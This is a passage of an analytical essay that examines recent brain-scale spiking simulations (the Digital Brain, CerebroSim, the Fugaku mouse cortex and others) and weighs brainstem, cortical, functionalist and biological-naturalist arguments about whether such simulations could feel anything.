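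The team scanned Feng's head in several ways and divided the brain into 23,863 cubes, or voxels, each three millimetres across. One scan measured the grey matter in each voxel, and the team assigned neurons in proportion, about 834,000 to an average voxel of cortex. Another scan tracked water moving along nerve fibres, and the team used it to estimate how strongly each pair of voxels is connected. Such a scan can't show which way a fibre carries signals. It also can't show individual synapses, so the program drew these at random to fit the estimated strengths. Inside each voxel of cortex, the neurons follow a layered plan taken from the visual cortex of cats. In the rest of the brain, including the cerebellum, each voxel is a random mixture of excitatory and inhibitory neurons.

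The paper gives 47.8 trillion as the number of synapses, but this is about twice what its other figures imply. Neurons in the cortex and the structures just below it receive an average of 1,000 inputs each, and those in the brainstem and cerebellum receive 100. There are 16.97 billion neurons in the first group and 69.03 billion in the second, so the total should be

16.97 billion × 1,000 + 69.03 billion × 100 ≈ 23.9 trillion

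The likely explanation is double counting. In the model, every connection, whether excitatory or inhibitory, has two types of receptor, one fast and one slow. Counting each receptor type as a separate synapse would double the total to 47.8 trillion.

*On the path toward brain-scale simulations* (Wang and Aimone, 2024), a commentary published with the paper, puts the number of synapses in the human brain at about a quadrillion, while Feng and colleagues use 100 trillion. The simulation's 23.9 trillion connections are about 2 percent of the higher estimate and 24 percent of the lower one.

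Lu and colleagues ran the full network on 14,012 GPUs. They adjusted the strength of excitation to set the average firing rate to about 7, 15 or 30 spikes per second. Simulating one second of activity took 65, 79 and 119 seconds respectively, because more spikes mean more messages. In their 2023 preprint, they labelled these rates alpha, beta and gamma rhythms, but those terms refer to brain waves, in which many neurons become more and less active together. Neurons can average 7 spikes per second without producing an alpha rhythm.

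In the preprint's timing run, the team collected its statistics over only 4 seconds of simulated time and calculated the slowdown from the last 0.8 seconds. At the lowest firing rate, simulating those 4 seconds would have taken a little over four minutes.

### What the correlation of 0.93 means

The most impressive number in the 2024 paper is a correlation of 0.93 between the simulated brain at rest and Feng's own. Its meaning depends on what the team compared and how they fitted the model.

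They compared signals from functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow changes in neural activity. The simulation doesn't include blood, so the team used a standard set of equations to convert the firing rate in each voxel into the signal a scanner would pick up. This gives one number per voxel every 0.8 seconds.

They then fitted the model by adjusting its synapses. In the Digital Brain, the current that a neuron receives through one type of receptor is

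I = g · (E − V) · J

V is the neuron's voltage, and E is the voltage towards which the receptor pushes it. J jumps whenever a spike arrives and then decays. The maximum conductance, g, sets how strongly that type of input affects the neuron. The network has far too many neurons to fit a g for each one from a few minutes of scanning. The team instead assumed that the values for neurons of the same type in the same voxel, or in the same layer of a cortical voxel, come from a common distribution, and estimated only the distributions.

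The team fitted the conductances using a much smaller network, with 200 million neurons and an average of 100 synapses per neuron. The fitting algorithm runs several copies of the network with slightly different conductances. At each scanner measurement, it compares each copy's predicted signal with the real one and shifts the distributions of conductances towards values that would have given a better match. The team then ran the network again with the resulting series of values. To build a network of 86 billion neurons, they drew conductances from the same distributions and rescaled them for the larger number of inputs.

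The 0.93 therefore measures fit. The algorithm kept adjusting the model to follow Feng's signal, and the team then compared the model with that same signal. They also shifted one signal by two measurements relative to the other, because this gave the highest average correlation. A real test of prediction would have used a new scan of Feng, with all the conductances fixed beforehand.

Even a perfect fit would be little evidence that the model's neurons spike like those in Feng's brain. Before the comparison, the team filtered the scans to keep only fluctuations that take between 10 and 100 seconds, whereas a spike lasts about a millisecond. In the full model, one number represents hundreds of thousands of neurons, and a huge variety of spike patterns would produce the same number. The fit does show that the algorithm can make a spiking network follow a person's slow blood-oxygen signal.

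The match also appears to come from the small network, because the resting scan lasted 320 seconds, while the 4 seconds of the full-scale timing run would have yielded only five measurements per voxel. Lu and colleagues argue that any larger network sampled from the same distributions will produce a very similar signal. If they are right, the extra 85.8 billion neurons make hardly any difference to that signal, which is the only thing the team compared with a human brain.

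### A rating task without a rater

In a second experiment, one of the authors looked at pictures while lying in the scanner. In each of 30 trials, he saw a picture for three seconds and then had four seconds to rate how pleasant it made him feel, from 0 to 10. This is the only experiment with a human-scale network that involves anything like valence.

The Digital Brain received injected currents, not the pictures themselves. The team took the man's scan from the primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex, and worked out what currents would make the model's visual cortex produce the same signal. They injected these currents and let the activity spread, leaving the rest of the network with its settings from the resting state. The correlation with the real scan was 0.98 in the visual cortex, because the team had chosen the currents to reproduce the signal there. The average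 over the whole brain was 0.52.

The 0.52 is better evidence than the 0.93, because the team did not refit the model to the task outside the visual cortex. Signals did spread along the estimated connections in a partly realistic way, and regions with more connections to the visual cortex matched better. But a correlation of 0.52 means that the simulated and measured signals share only about a quarter of their variation. The input also came from the same scan as the signals the team was trying to match, and activity in different parts of a brain tends to rise and fall together anyway. It would help to know how well the visual cortex's measured signal correlates directly with those from the rest of the brain, without the simulation.

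The match was poorest deep in the brain, at 0.37 in the structures below the cortex and 0.35 in the brainstem. These regions include the amygdala and others important for emotion and arousal. The cerebellum reached 0.79 even though the model reduces it to random mixtures of two populations, so a high score on this test evidently doesn't require a realistic circuit.

Finally, the team tried to recover the man's ratings from the simulation. They trained a simple statistical model to predict the ratings from his real brain activity, then gave it the simulated activity. The model's predictions correlated with his real ratings at 0.575. The simulated network itself produced no ratings and had no means of producing any. It received information about the pictures through the man's visual cortex, and the statistical model extracted the scores from the network's activity. The result is compatible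 with the network feeling nothing about the pictures.

Wang and Aimone credit the team with the first simulation at this scale to both use measured biological constraints and attempt a cognitive task. They add that the experiments can "only" depict the brain "in broad strokes". That seems right, and the depiction is very rough for judging whether the simulation feels anything.

### CerebroSim and its 5,638 neurons

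In September 2026 CerebroSim passed the Digital Brain's synapse count by simulating the full network. It ran on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen that had ranked first in the world in June (Kovac, 2026, *China’s LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings*). The calculation took about 49 minutes, but Feng and colleagues don't say how many seconds of brain activity it covered, so nobody can work out the slowdown.

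The team built the network from brain scans, much as the Fudan group did, but did not report fitting it to a recorded signal. They plot the spikes of only 5,638 neurons, or about one in every 15 million, all from four voxels of the cortex that handles touch. In the "normal" condition these neurons fire steadily, while in the "epilepsy" condition the excitatory ones fire in irregular clusters.

In the simulated human brain, "epilepsy" refers to a pattern of dots in a plot, which the team interprets by eye and does not compare with recordings from patients. They acknowledge an "apparent mismatch" between the output of spiking networks and functional MRI signals, and hope that better models of blood flow will reduce it. The run is strong evidence that LineShine can handle a network of this size, but much weaker evidence that the network behaves like a brain.

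### The network that JUPITER could hold

Golosio and colleagues state that their software could handle a spiking network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on JUPITER, Europe's new supercomputer at Jülich. That is as many neurons as in the human cortex, but their paper does not report running a network of that size. The largest network they ran had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, on 1,024 GPUs of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer. The projected network has almost 90 times as many neurons and almost 40 times as many synapses.

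The team's method of projecting to larger networks is sensible. The operators of Leonardo didn't allow larger runs, so they had each of four GPUs build the share of a much bigger network that it would hold if thousands of other GPUs were building the rest. This gave estimates of how much memory each GPU would need and how long construction would take. For sizes that the team could also run in full, the estimates were mostly close, though the faster settings used more memory than predicted. But the network had no spiking activity in these trials, because most of it didn't exist.

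Press coverage blurred this difference. Futurism's *Computer Brain* reported that the team had "demonstrated" that a spiking network matching the cortex's 20 billion neurons could be scaled up and run on JUPITER. Readers could easily conclude that the network had already run. There seems to be no published account of a full-size run since.

Even with 20 billion neurons, as many as a human cortex, a full run would also lack almost all of the cortex's anatomy. The test network has no layers or areas, only one excitatory and one inhibitory population, and any neuron can connect to any other. Golosio and colleagues chose it because it is easy to scale up, and they point out that a realistic cortex would need more structured wiring.

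### The runs compared

The table covers the main recent runs and the JUPITER projection. These networks output a record of spikes or a simulated brain scan, and none of them acts on anything. Chris Eliasmith's Spaun, by contrast, has only a few million neurons but takes images of digits as input and draws its answers with a simulated arm.

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Type of neuron | Source of wiring | Input and output | Simulated time and slowdown |
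|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | compartmental, passive dendrites | atlas of mouse brain connections | no detailed sensory input; spikes and voltages | length not announced; up to 32 |
| Macaque visual areas, as run in 2025 | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | point | tracer studies in macaques | random background spikes; spikes | about 15 |
| Digital Brain, 2024 | 86 billion (200 million for fitting) | 47.8 trillion stated, probably 23.9 trillion connections | point | one man's scans, cat cortex, random within voxels | noise, or currents inferred from a scan; simulated scan | 4 seconds in the timing run; 65 to 119 |
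| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | point | brain scans, random within those limits | random background spikes; spikes | length not stated; slowdown unknown |
| Jülich test network on Leonardo, 2025 | 230 million | 2.59 trillion | point | random | background drive; spikes | slowdown varies with memory settings |
| Jülich test network on JUPITER | 20 billion | 100 trillion | point | random | none | projection only |

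## What do these models leave out, and does it matter for feeling?

Zanichelli and colleagues place models between simulation and emulation by grading them on seven dimensions, each with four levels: wiring, share of the brain's neurons, cell types, plasticity (changes in synapses through use), neuron detail, neuromodulation and time resolution. They call a model that reaches certain levels a "minimal brain emulation", but it is still only a candidate, because how well it predicts a real brain is assessed separately.

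*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a web summary, lists the minimum requirements for a brain emulation. The model must include nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate connectome down to individual synapses, have diverse cell types, use at least point neurons, and run at the timescale of spikes. Plasticity and neuromodulation aren't on the list. Leaving them out is reasonable if the aim is to predict a few seconds of brain activity, but neuromodulation is one of the first things to check when asking whether a model feels anything.

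*A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) uses a stricter working definition, in which a "biologically faithful" emulation also needs compartmental neurons, non-neural cells, synapses that grow and disappear, interacting neuromodulators and a virtual body. Schons, who led the project behind the scale, thinks no existing brain model is fully accurate.

### Scoring four models

Zanichelli and colleagues rated twelve simulations on ten dimensions. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the simulations did well on connectivity and badly on behavioural tests. The scores below come instead from applying the wording of the seven-part scale to what the builders of four models have published, and some are debatable. Scores range from zero (least lifelike) to three (most lifelike).

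| Dimension | Minimum | Blue Brain rat region, 2026 | Mouse cortex on Fugaku | Digital Brain | Macaque visual areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 in cortex, 1 elsewhere | 2 |
| Share of neurons | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Cell types | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 in cortex, 1 elsewhere | 2 |
| Plasticity | none | 1 | 0 (none announced) | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron detail | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Neuromodulation | none | 0 | 0 (none announced) | 0 | 0 |
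| Time resolution | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

None of the four models is a minimal brain emulation. They all fail on wiring, because nobody has traced the connections of any mammalian brain. Only the Digital Brain meets the minimum for neurons. Blue Brain has the most lifelike cells, with neurons in 60 shapes and synapses that weaken with use and then recover, but it has only 4.2 million neurons, about 2 percent as many as a rat's brain.

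The scale has no dimension for the number of synapses, so the Digital Brain isn't rated lower for giving each cortical neuron an average of only 1,000 inputs. Lu and colleagues put the real number as high as 10,000.

The scale measures how closely a model resembles a brain in general. A model could gain several points from features that have nothing to do with feeling, so the sum of the columns is not a probability of feeling.

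### What 13 percent of a mouse brain leaves out

The Fugaku model shows how misleading a single score can be. Its 9 million neurons are a small share of the roughly 70 million in a mouse's brain:

9 million / 70 million ≈ 13 percent

But about 52 million of the mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement. A few people are born without a cerebellum, and they move clumsily and often speak unclearly but are plainly conscious. If we leave the cerebellum out of the count, the model has half of the remaining neurons:

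9 million / (70 million − 52 million) = 50 percent

The missing half matters more for feeling. It includes the thalamus, the amygdala, the hypothalamus, which regulates hunger, thirst and body temperature, and the brainstem, which connects the brain to the spinal cord. The model therefore has the cortex, which a mouse uses to perceive and plan, but lacks most of the structures that monitor the mouse's body.

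These structures are small, so omitting them has little effect on whether a model meets a threshold based on neuron numbers. In their full report, Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" if it has 90 percent of the neurons, but their web summary sets the threshold at 95 percent of both neurons and volume. In the Digital Brain, the brainstem has about 50 million of the 86 billion neurons (0.06 percent) and 2 percent of the voxels, so the model could still pass both tests without it.

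The Fugaku model also has fewer synapses per neuron than real mouse cortex. The reconstructed cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex has 523 million synapses, or roughly 4,400 per neuron, while the model has about 2,900 per neuron. The comparison is crude, since many fibres in the real sample come from cells outside it. More importantly, the model's synapses follow statistical rules. If a mouse's fear of a particular smell depends on which cells connect to which, a network built from averages doesn't contain that fear.

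Statistical wiring doesn't rule out feeling. No two mice have the same connections, yet presumably all mice can suffer. On a functionalist view, the model needs the right kind of circuit, but nobody knows how much a circuit can differ from a real one and still be the right kind.

### Which of the gaps could matter?

Fine time resolution is probably the least important thing these models leave out. The Digital Brain can run in steps of one millisecond, and after a simulated second its voltages differ by around 5 percent from those of a run with steps a thousand times shorter. The error grows in longer runs. But real neurons are noisy too, and it would be odd if feeling depended on such exact voltages.

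A lack of plasticity is more serious but doesn't seem to rule out feeling in the moment. In 2010, Justin Feinstein and colleagues showed sad films to five patients with severe amnesia. The patients soon forgot the films but went on feeling sad. Evidently, people can feel something about an event without forming a lasting memory of it. The patients' other synapses could still change, however, so the study doesn't show that a completely fixed network could feel.

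The level of detail in simulated neurons could matter for feeling. Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum reported in 2020 that three different anaesthetics disrupted signals from the top branches to the cell body in large neurons in layer 5 of the mouse cortex. This coupling between the branches and the cell body may be necessary for consciousness. Networks of point neurons lack it entirely, and the Fugaku neurons can reproduce it only in part because their dendrites conduct only passively. The Blue Brain neurons have active dendrites. However, an anaesthetic changes many things at once, so the loss of coupling may be a side effect of losing consciousness and not the cause.

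Neuromodulation, the brain's slow chemical signalling, is the omission most obviously connected with feeling. Opioids, amphetamines and antidepressants all act on it, and they can change a person's mood without changing what the person sees or hears. None of the four models includes it. Lu and colleagues list a dozen "D-type" receptors, presumably for dopamine, among the things they left out.

Adding dopamine to a model would not by itself add pleasure, because dopamine seems to have more to do with wanting than with enjoying. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in rats' brains and found that the rats no longer sought food but still licked their lips at sugar as normal rats do.

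It also matters how a modeller adds slow chemical control. The Blue Brain group's model of the rat hippocampus includes the effects of acetylcholine on cells and synapses, but the experimenter chooses the dose. In an animal, the brain releases such chemicals in response to events, such as food or a threat. Philip Shiu and colleagues' 2024 model of the fruit fly brain, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe, includes the neurons that release dopamine and serotonin. But it treats them as ordinary excitatory neurons, so it leaves out their slow chemical effects.

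### The case that feeling starts in the brainstem

Cortex-only models leave out the brainstem, where several neuroscientists think affect (experience that feels good or bad) begins. If they are right, a simulated cortex alone has no feelings, however accurate the simulation is.

Björn Merker made the best-known argument in *Consciousness without a Cerebral Cortex* (2007). An animal has many needs but only one body, so it must constantly decide which need is most urgent, what nearby is relevant to it, and what to do next. Merker locates this process at the top of the brainstem. The superior colliculus maps the animal's surroundings, and the neighbouring periaqueductal grey combines signals about pain, danger and bodily need. Merker thinks that a simple kind of experience arises from combining this information, and that the cortex makes it richer.

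Part of the evidence comes from mid-twentieth-century surgeries in which Wilder Penfield and Herbert Jasper removed large pieces of cortex from epilepsy patients under local anaesthetic. The patients stayed awake and kept talking. The surgeons concluded that no particular piece of cortex was necessary for consciousness, though they always left most of the cortex in place.

Children with hydranencephaly are a more extreme test. Most of their cortex is destroyed before birth, usually because its blood supply fails, and fluid fills the space, but the brainstem survives. Merker read more than 26,000 messages among parents and carers of these children and spent a week with five of the families. The children were often awake and alert. They smiled and laughed, and they fussed or arched their backs when displeased. Some preferred particular toys or tunes, and a familiar adult could lead a child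 from smiling to giggling to great excitement.

Alan Shewmon and colleagues had reported similar behaviour in 1999 in four children with almost no cortex. They found that the children could tell familiar people from strangers, and argued that doctors who expect such children to be vegetative give them too little stimulation to develop.

In *Affective Neuroscience* (1998), Jaak Panksepp described seven emotional systems in animals, including those for fear, rage, care and play, and traced their core circuits to regions below the cortex. Weak electrical currents in these regions produce coordinated emotional behaviour. Animals also work to switch the current on or off, depending on the site, which suggests that it feels good or bad to them. Young rats that lost their cortex soon after birth still play-fight.

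Mark Solms developed this view in *The Hidden Spring* (2021). A living body has to keep quantities such as temperature, oxygen and blood sugar within narrow limits. He argues that feeling is how an animal registers that it is moving out of those limits or back within them, so thirst feels bad and drinking feels good. He also relies on the fact that very small injuries to the brainstem can abolish consciousness. In 2016, David Fischer and colleagues compared 12 patients whose brainstem injuries had put them in a coma with 24 whose injuries had not. The injuries that caused comas mostly overlapped in one small area in the upper part of the pons, which is the middle section of the brainstem.

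The coma evidence is weaker than it looks, because the brainstem might only switch on a cortex that produces feeling, as a plug powers a television without producing the picture. Solms replies that arousal is more than a power supply, because the chemical systems that keep us awake also change our mood. Arousal and affect are therefore closely connected, but a cortex that produces feeling would presumably depend on those chemicals too.

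The children's reactions are harder to dismiss. Many of the children have some remaining cortex, typically towards the back of the head, and a critic could attribute their reactions to it. But Merker points out that the surviving cortex doesn't match their abilities. They often hear well with little or no auditory cortex, and see poorly even when some visual cortex survives.

A better objection is that emotional behaviour may not require feeling. In 1978 Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren cut the connections between rats' brainstems and the brain regions above them. The rats no longer ate on their own, but they still swallowed sugar water and gaped at bitter liquid as a disgusted rat would. Either a brainstem can feel disgust by itself or an animal can show disgust without feeling it, and we can't determine which from this experiment. We also can't be sure that a smile reflects feeling.

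Adults who lose most of their cortical function through injury also don't behave like these children. They often enter a vegetative state, in which they open their eyes and have sleep-wake cycles but show no sign of awareness. Children who never had much cortex may have developed other circuits in its place. If so, their abilities show what a brainstem can do when it develops without much cortex, which may be more than it does in other people.

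### The case for the cortex

The rival view is that the brainstem supplies arousal and reflexes, while feelings arise in the cortex. Its best evidence concerns pain, because how strong a pain is and how much it bothers us can vary separately.

In 1997, Pierre Rainville and colleagues separated the unpleasantness of pain from the sensation of it. They hypnotised volunteers, had them put a hand in painfully hot water, and suggested that it was more unpleasant or less unpleasant than before. The volunteers' ratings of unpleasantness changed, although the water stayed at the same temperature. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of each hemisphere, also changed. Activity in the primary somatosensory cortex, which registers touch, did not change in step with the unpleasantness.

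Brain damage suggests something similar. Surgeons have sometimes cut into the cingulate cortex to treat severe chronic pain, and some patients said afterwards that the pain was still there but troubled them less. Damage to the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, can lead to pain asymbolia. People with this condition recognise a pinprick as painful but don't mind it, and some smile.

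A viral infection destroyed nearly all of one patient's insula and anterior cingulate cortex on both sides, along with the amygdala, but when Feinstein and colleagues tested him in 2016, he still experienced pain as strongly unpleasant. The two cortical regions influence how bad pain feels, at least in most people, but they don't seem to be strictly necessary for pain to feel bad. Those who think feeling depends on the cortex can answer that other cortical regions took over, while Merker and Solms would say that the feeling never depended on the cortex.

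Even if the cortical view is right, it adds little to the case that two of the models could feel. The region in the Blue Brain model is part of the somatosensory cortex, where activity did not track the unpleasantness of pain in Rainville's experiment. The macaque model includes vision-related areas but not the insula or anterior cingulate cortex.

The Fugaku model is a better candidate on this view. The Allen Institute's atlas divides each half of the mouse cortex into 43 areas, including the cingulate and insular areas. The model has 86 regions, twice that number, so it very probably includes these areas on both sides. If feeling needs only a cortex, the model has all the right parts in rough form.

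Even if the simulated cortex could feel, something would still have to make it feel bad. In a living mouse, signals from injured tissue reach the cingulate and insular cortex through the spinal cord, brainstem and thalamus. The model has none of these structures, and the announced run simulated a cortex at rest. Spontaneous firing in the simulated cingulate cortex isn't evidence of distress, because in people the same region is also active during mental effort, surprise and many other painless states.

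If affect starts in the brainstem, a cortex-only model has no feelings. If it arises in the cortex, the model lacks the inputs that normally produce a feeling, which someone could add later. If the cortex and brainstem produce feelings together, as intermediate views hold, the model is again missing something essential.

### Cortex cut off from the rest of the brain

The closest biological comparison to a simulated cortex is living cortex without input or output. The philosopher Tim Bayne and the neuroscientists Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini discussed such cases in *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (2020). They define an island of awareness as a stream of consciousness that isn't shaped by sensory input from the outside world or the body and can't be expressed through movement. Their possible examples are a brain kept working outside the body, brain tissue grown from stem cells, and a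 surgically disconnected hemisphere.

Dreams make the idea that cortex could be conscious alone seem less strange, because a dreamer has vivid experiences while largely cut off from the surroundings and unable to act. But dreams don't show that it can be, because a dreamer's cortex is still connected to the brainstem and still receives signals from the body.

Disconnected hemispheres are a more direct test of this. In a hemispherotomy, surgeons treat severe epilepsy by cutting the fibres that connect the damaged hemisphere, or much of it, to the rest of the brain. They leave the tissue in the skull with its blood supply. The patient wakes up and talks using the other hemisphere, but the isolated one has no way to answer questions.

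In 2025, Michele Colombo, Massimini and colleagues published scalp-electrode recordings from ten awake children, taken before this operation and months to years after it. After surgery, the isolated cortex produced large slow waves, fewer than two per second, like those of deep sleep. The team also measured how steeply the signal's power falls from slow to fast frequencies. In the isolated cortex it fell as steeply as in deep dreamless sleep, general anaesthesia or a vegetative state, while activity in the connected hemisphere looked like that of an awake brain.

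This suggests that a cortex needs the brainstem's activating systems to stay awake, and without them settles into something like permanent sleep. It doesn't prove that the isolated hemisphere has no experience, because people woken from sleep with slow waves sometimes report dreams, and children with Angelman syndrome, a genetic disorder, have large slow waves while awake and obviously conscious. The disconnected tissue was also diseased before the operation, though the comparison with earlier recordings makes disease alone an unlikely explanation.

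Smaller pieces of cortex are even less active. When Igor Timofeev and colleagues isolated small slabs of cortex in anaesthetised cats in 2000, the slabs were mostly silent, with occasional bursts of activity. The 2026 Blue Brain model, which represents a piece of cortex without its usual inputs, produced no activity in its first runs.

The simulations differ from living tissue because modellers replace the missing input with noise or random spikes. If a simulated cortex looks awake under these conditions, we can't infer that it has whatever a sleeping cortex lacks.

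The comparison with a disconnected human hemisphere weakens the case for feeling in cortex-only models, but only to a degree. Such a hemisphere has living cells, real wiring and synapses shaped by years of experience, yet it is still doubtful whether it is conscious. A statistical copy of a mouse's cortex has a weaker claim. But the hemisphere might be unconscious only because it is in permanent slow-wave sleep, and a modeller can choose a different state for a simulation. Someone who thinks awake-like activity in a cortex is enough for experience should take a simulation driven to produce it more seriously than the isolated hemisphere. Measures such as the PCI are meant to distinguish these states.

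### Why the Digital Brain's brainstem doesn't settle it

The Digital Brain is the only one of the four models with a region labelled as brainstem, but the label refers to a location in a scan, so it doesn't by itself answer Merker's objection. The region consists of 480 voxels with roughly 100,000 neurons each. Like every voxel outside the cortex, each is a random network of one excitatory and one inhibitory population. An average neuron receives 100 inputs, about 56 of them from its own voxel.

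The team built the voxels of the cerebellum and the brainstem by the same method. Apart from their connections to other voxels, the two kinds of voxel differ mainly in how many neurons they contain and how many of their inputs are local. In a living person, the cerebellum and the brainstem do different jobs. The method leaves out whatever makes the brainstem special on Merker's or Solms's account.

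The voxels are also too coarse. Each is three millimetres wide, while the locus coeruleus, which supplies noradrenaline to most of the brain, is a strip of cells only about two millimetres thick, so a single voxel can mix it with unrelated neighbours. Separating them would achieve little, though, because the model has no noradrenaline.

The Digital Brain also can't represent long-range inhibition, which Merker's account needs. Lu and colleagues assumed that all connections between voxels are excitatory, so the model's inhibitory neurons act only within their own voxel. In a real brain, the substantia nigra inhibits the superior colliculus from some distance away, and the eyes turn towards a target when this inhibition briefly stops. Such long-range inhibition helps an animal select one action and suppress the others.

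The model's brainstem also has no body to regulate. It receives no signals from a heart, lungs or gut, and no firing pattern makes the model's situation better or worse. On Solms's account, feeling is about keeping a body within its limits, so a brainstem without a body has nothing for its feelings to be about.

The simulated brainstem's poor match with the scanner data in the picture-rating task is only weak evidence against it, because pulsing arteries nearby make a real brainstem hard to scan. A better match would also have been only weak evidence for it, since a circuit that weighs an animal's needs can look the same in a scan as a random network.

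Lu and colleagues suggest that more realistic models of particular regions, such as the hippocampus, could replace parts of the Digital Brain. Someone could do the same for the brainstem, using a model with separate nuclei, long-range inhibition and chemical signals that change how the rest of the network behaves. That would be a much smaller job than simulating another 86 billion neurons, and it would do far more to make the Digital Brain a candidate for feeling.

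## Could a computer simulation of a brain feel anything at all?

A more realistic brainstem would bring the Digital Brain closer to feeling only if software can feel at all. Functionalists think it can. Others think feeling requires living matter, or hardware with a particular physical structure.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects. Pain, for example, is the state that injury produces and that makes an animal pull away, guard the wound and avoid the place in future. Elamrani (2025), in *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness*, traces the classic version of functionalism to Hilary Putnam's work in the 1960s. If functionalism is right, systems made of different materials can have the same mental states. Ned Block objected in 1978 that this would attribute minds to some very strange systems. A hundred billion people with radios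 could each play the part of one neuron and together copy a brain's organisation, but it is hard to believe that the crowd as a whole would feel pain.

The best-known argument for functionalism comes from the philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience.) It runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a brain of silicon chips could have exactly your brain's organisation but no experience. Each chip responds to its inputs just as the neuron in that position does, so the silicon brain also produces the same behaviour.
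2. There is then a series of possible brains between yours and the silicon one, each with one more chip and one fewer neuron than the last.
3. Somewhere along the series experience disappears, either suddenly or gradually.
4. It is implausible that it disappears suddenly, because a single neuron would then make the difference between rich experience and none.
5. If it fades, someone in the middle of the series sees a pale pink where you see bright red. But this person's brain has your organisation, so they sincerely say that they see bright red. They are rational and attentive, yet completely wrong about their own experience.
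6. That is implausible too, so we should reject the supposition in step 1.

Step 5 is the easiest to challenge. The chips reproduce everything that leads to a report, so the person would say "bright red" whatever had happened to their experience. Their failure to notice a change is not evidence that their experience stayed the same. Chalmers can reply that the argument doesn't rest on the report alone. We know of no case in which a person whose thinking is sound is so wrong about their own experience, and it would be odd if the laws of nature allowed it.

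In Chalmers's second case, surgeons install a silicon copy of your visual system beside the original, with a switch between them. If the copy produced an experience of blue where your neurons produce red, flipping the switch back and forth would change your experience between red and blue without your noticing.

The conclusion is that any system with the same fine-grained organisation has the same experience. This doesn't guarantee that a silicon brain is possible. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle could be true even if only neurons, glia and similar cells can have the required organisation.

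### What this would mean for a statistical copy

Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons one at a time requires that only the material changes, so it doesn't apply to the Fugaku model. The model also simplifies the neurons and connects them by statistical rules. If a surgeon replaced a living mouse's neurons with the model's and connected them by those rules, the mouse's behaviour would soon break down. At most, Chalmers's argument could show that silicon is no obstacle to feeling.

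To go further, a functionalist has to assume that a brain can be rewired a good deal and still feel. The natural variation between mice only weakly supports this, because every healthy mouse has wiring that works well enough for it to find food and escape predators. Nobody has shown that connections drawn at random from a table work that well.

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, express the assumption as an inequality:

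difference in experience ≤ L · difference in organisation

L is a fixed number that describes how sensitive experience is to changes in organisation. If two systems are nearly identical, the inequality implies that their experiences are too. But nobody knows L, and a statistical copy differs from a real cortex in many ways at once, so the inequality is compatible with the copy having anything from mouse-like feeling to none.

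In Chalmers's series, a separate chip takes each neuron's place and signals to the same neighbours. In an ordinary simulation, each neuron is a set of numbers in memory, and one processor updates many neurons in turn. Functionalists usually argue that this difference doesn't matter because the numbers still affect each other in the right pattern, but most of their opponents reject this argument.

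### Searle's storm

The philosopher John Searle pointed out in 1980 that a simulated rainstorm does not make anyone wet. He later added that a program that simulates a stomach will not digest a pizza. On this view, a simulated brain represents the processes that cause experience but does not contain them.

Searle's best-known argument is about understanding. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for answering Chinese questions. The answers are good, but the person understands none of them, and Searle thinks a computer is in the same position. Some critics replied that a program could copy the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle answered by imagining a man who opens and closes valves in a huge system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in that brain. The right answers come out, but Searle argued that neither the man nor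 the pipes understand Chinese. He concluded that copying the pattern of firing leaves out the brain's power to cause mental states. He allowed that other materials might have that power, but held that running a program isn't enough to provide it.

The storm comparison works only if feeling is like wetness, which a simulation lacks because wetness requires actual water. But feeling may be more like addition, which a simulated pocket calculator really does perform, because adding depends only on the pattern of steps. The two sides disagree about which of these feeling resembles, so the comparison can't settle the question.

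Kanai and Ma develop this reply. They agree with Searle that merely describing a machine as a brain doesn't make it one, and ask that its physical parts have the right effects on each other. Their example has two memory cells, x and y, that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, x takes the old value of y, and y becomes 1 if exactly one of the old x and the input is 1. The output is x. If both cells start at 0 and the input is a single 1 followed by zeros, the system does this:

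| Step | Input | x (output) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A recording that plays 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 matches this output. But if we change the first input to 0, the real system produces only zeros, while the recording still plays the same sequence. A look-up table with the right output for every possible series of inputs would pass that test, but it would fail a second one, in which we hold y at 0 from step 1 onwards. The real system then never outputs a 1, but we can't make the same change to the table because no part of it has y's function.

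By this standard, most of the brain simulations do more than describe a network. If someone changes one neuron's voltage in memory, the rest of the run changes as the equations require. CerebroSim is more doubtful because it regenerates its synapses from a random seed whenever a neuron fires. No lasting part of the machine corresponds to a particular synapse, so there is nothing to adjust to strengthen that synapse alone.

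Kanai and Ma's main result is that if experience depends on this kind of organisation, a machine with the same organisation as a brain has the same experience. They admit that this follows almost directly from their definitions, and they don't claim that any existing computer has that organisation. A simulation can fully reproduce the organisation of its model and still be very unlike a mouse.

### Seth and the living body

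The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), doubts that computation is enough for consciousness and ties it instead to being alive. A living cell constantly rebuilds itself and uses energy to avoid falling apart. Seth thinks the brain's most basic job is to predict and control the state of the body, and that feelings are rooted in this work. A program can represent blood sugar as a number, but the computer running it is in no danger when that number falls.

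A functionalist can accept this account of feeling, which resembles Solms's, and give the model a simulated body with simulated needs. On Seth's view this wouldn't be enough, because neither the simulated body nor the machine would be keeping itself alive.

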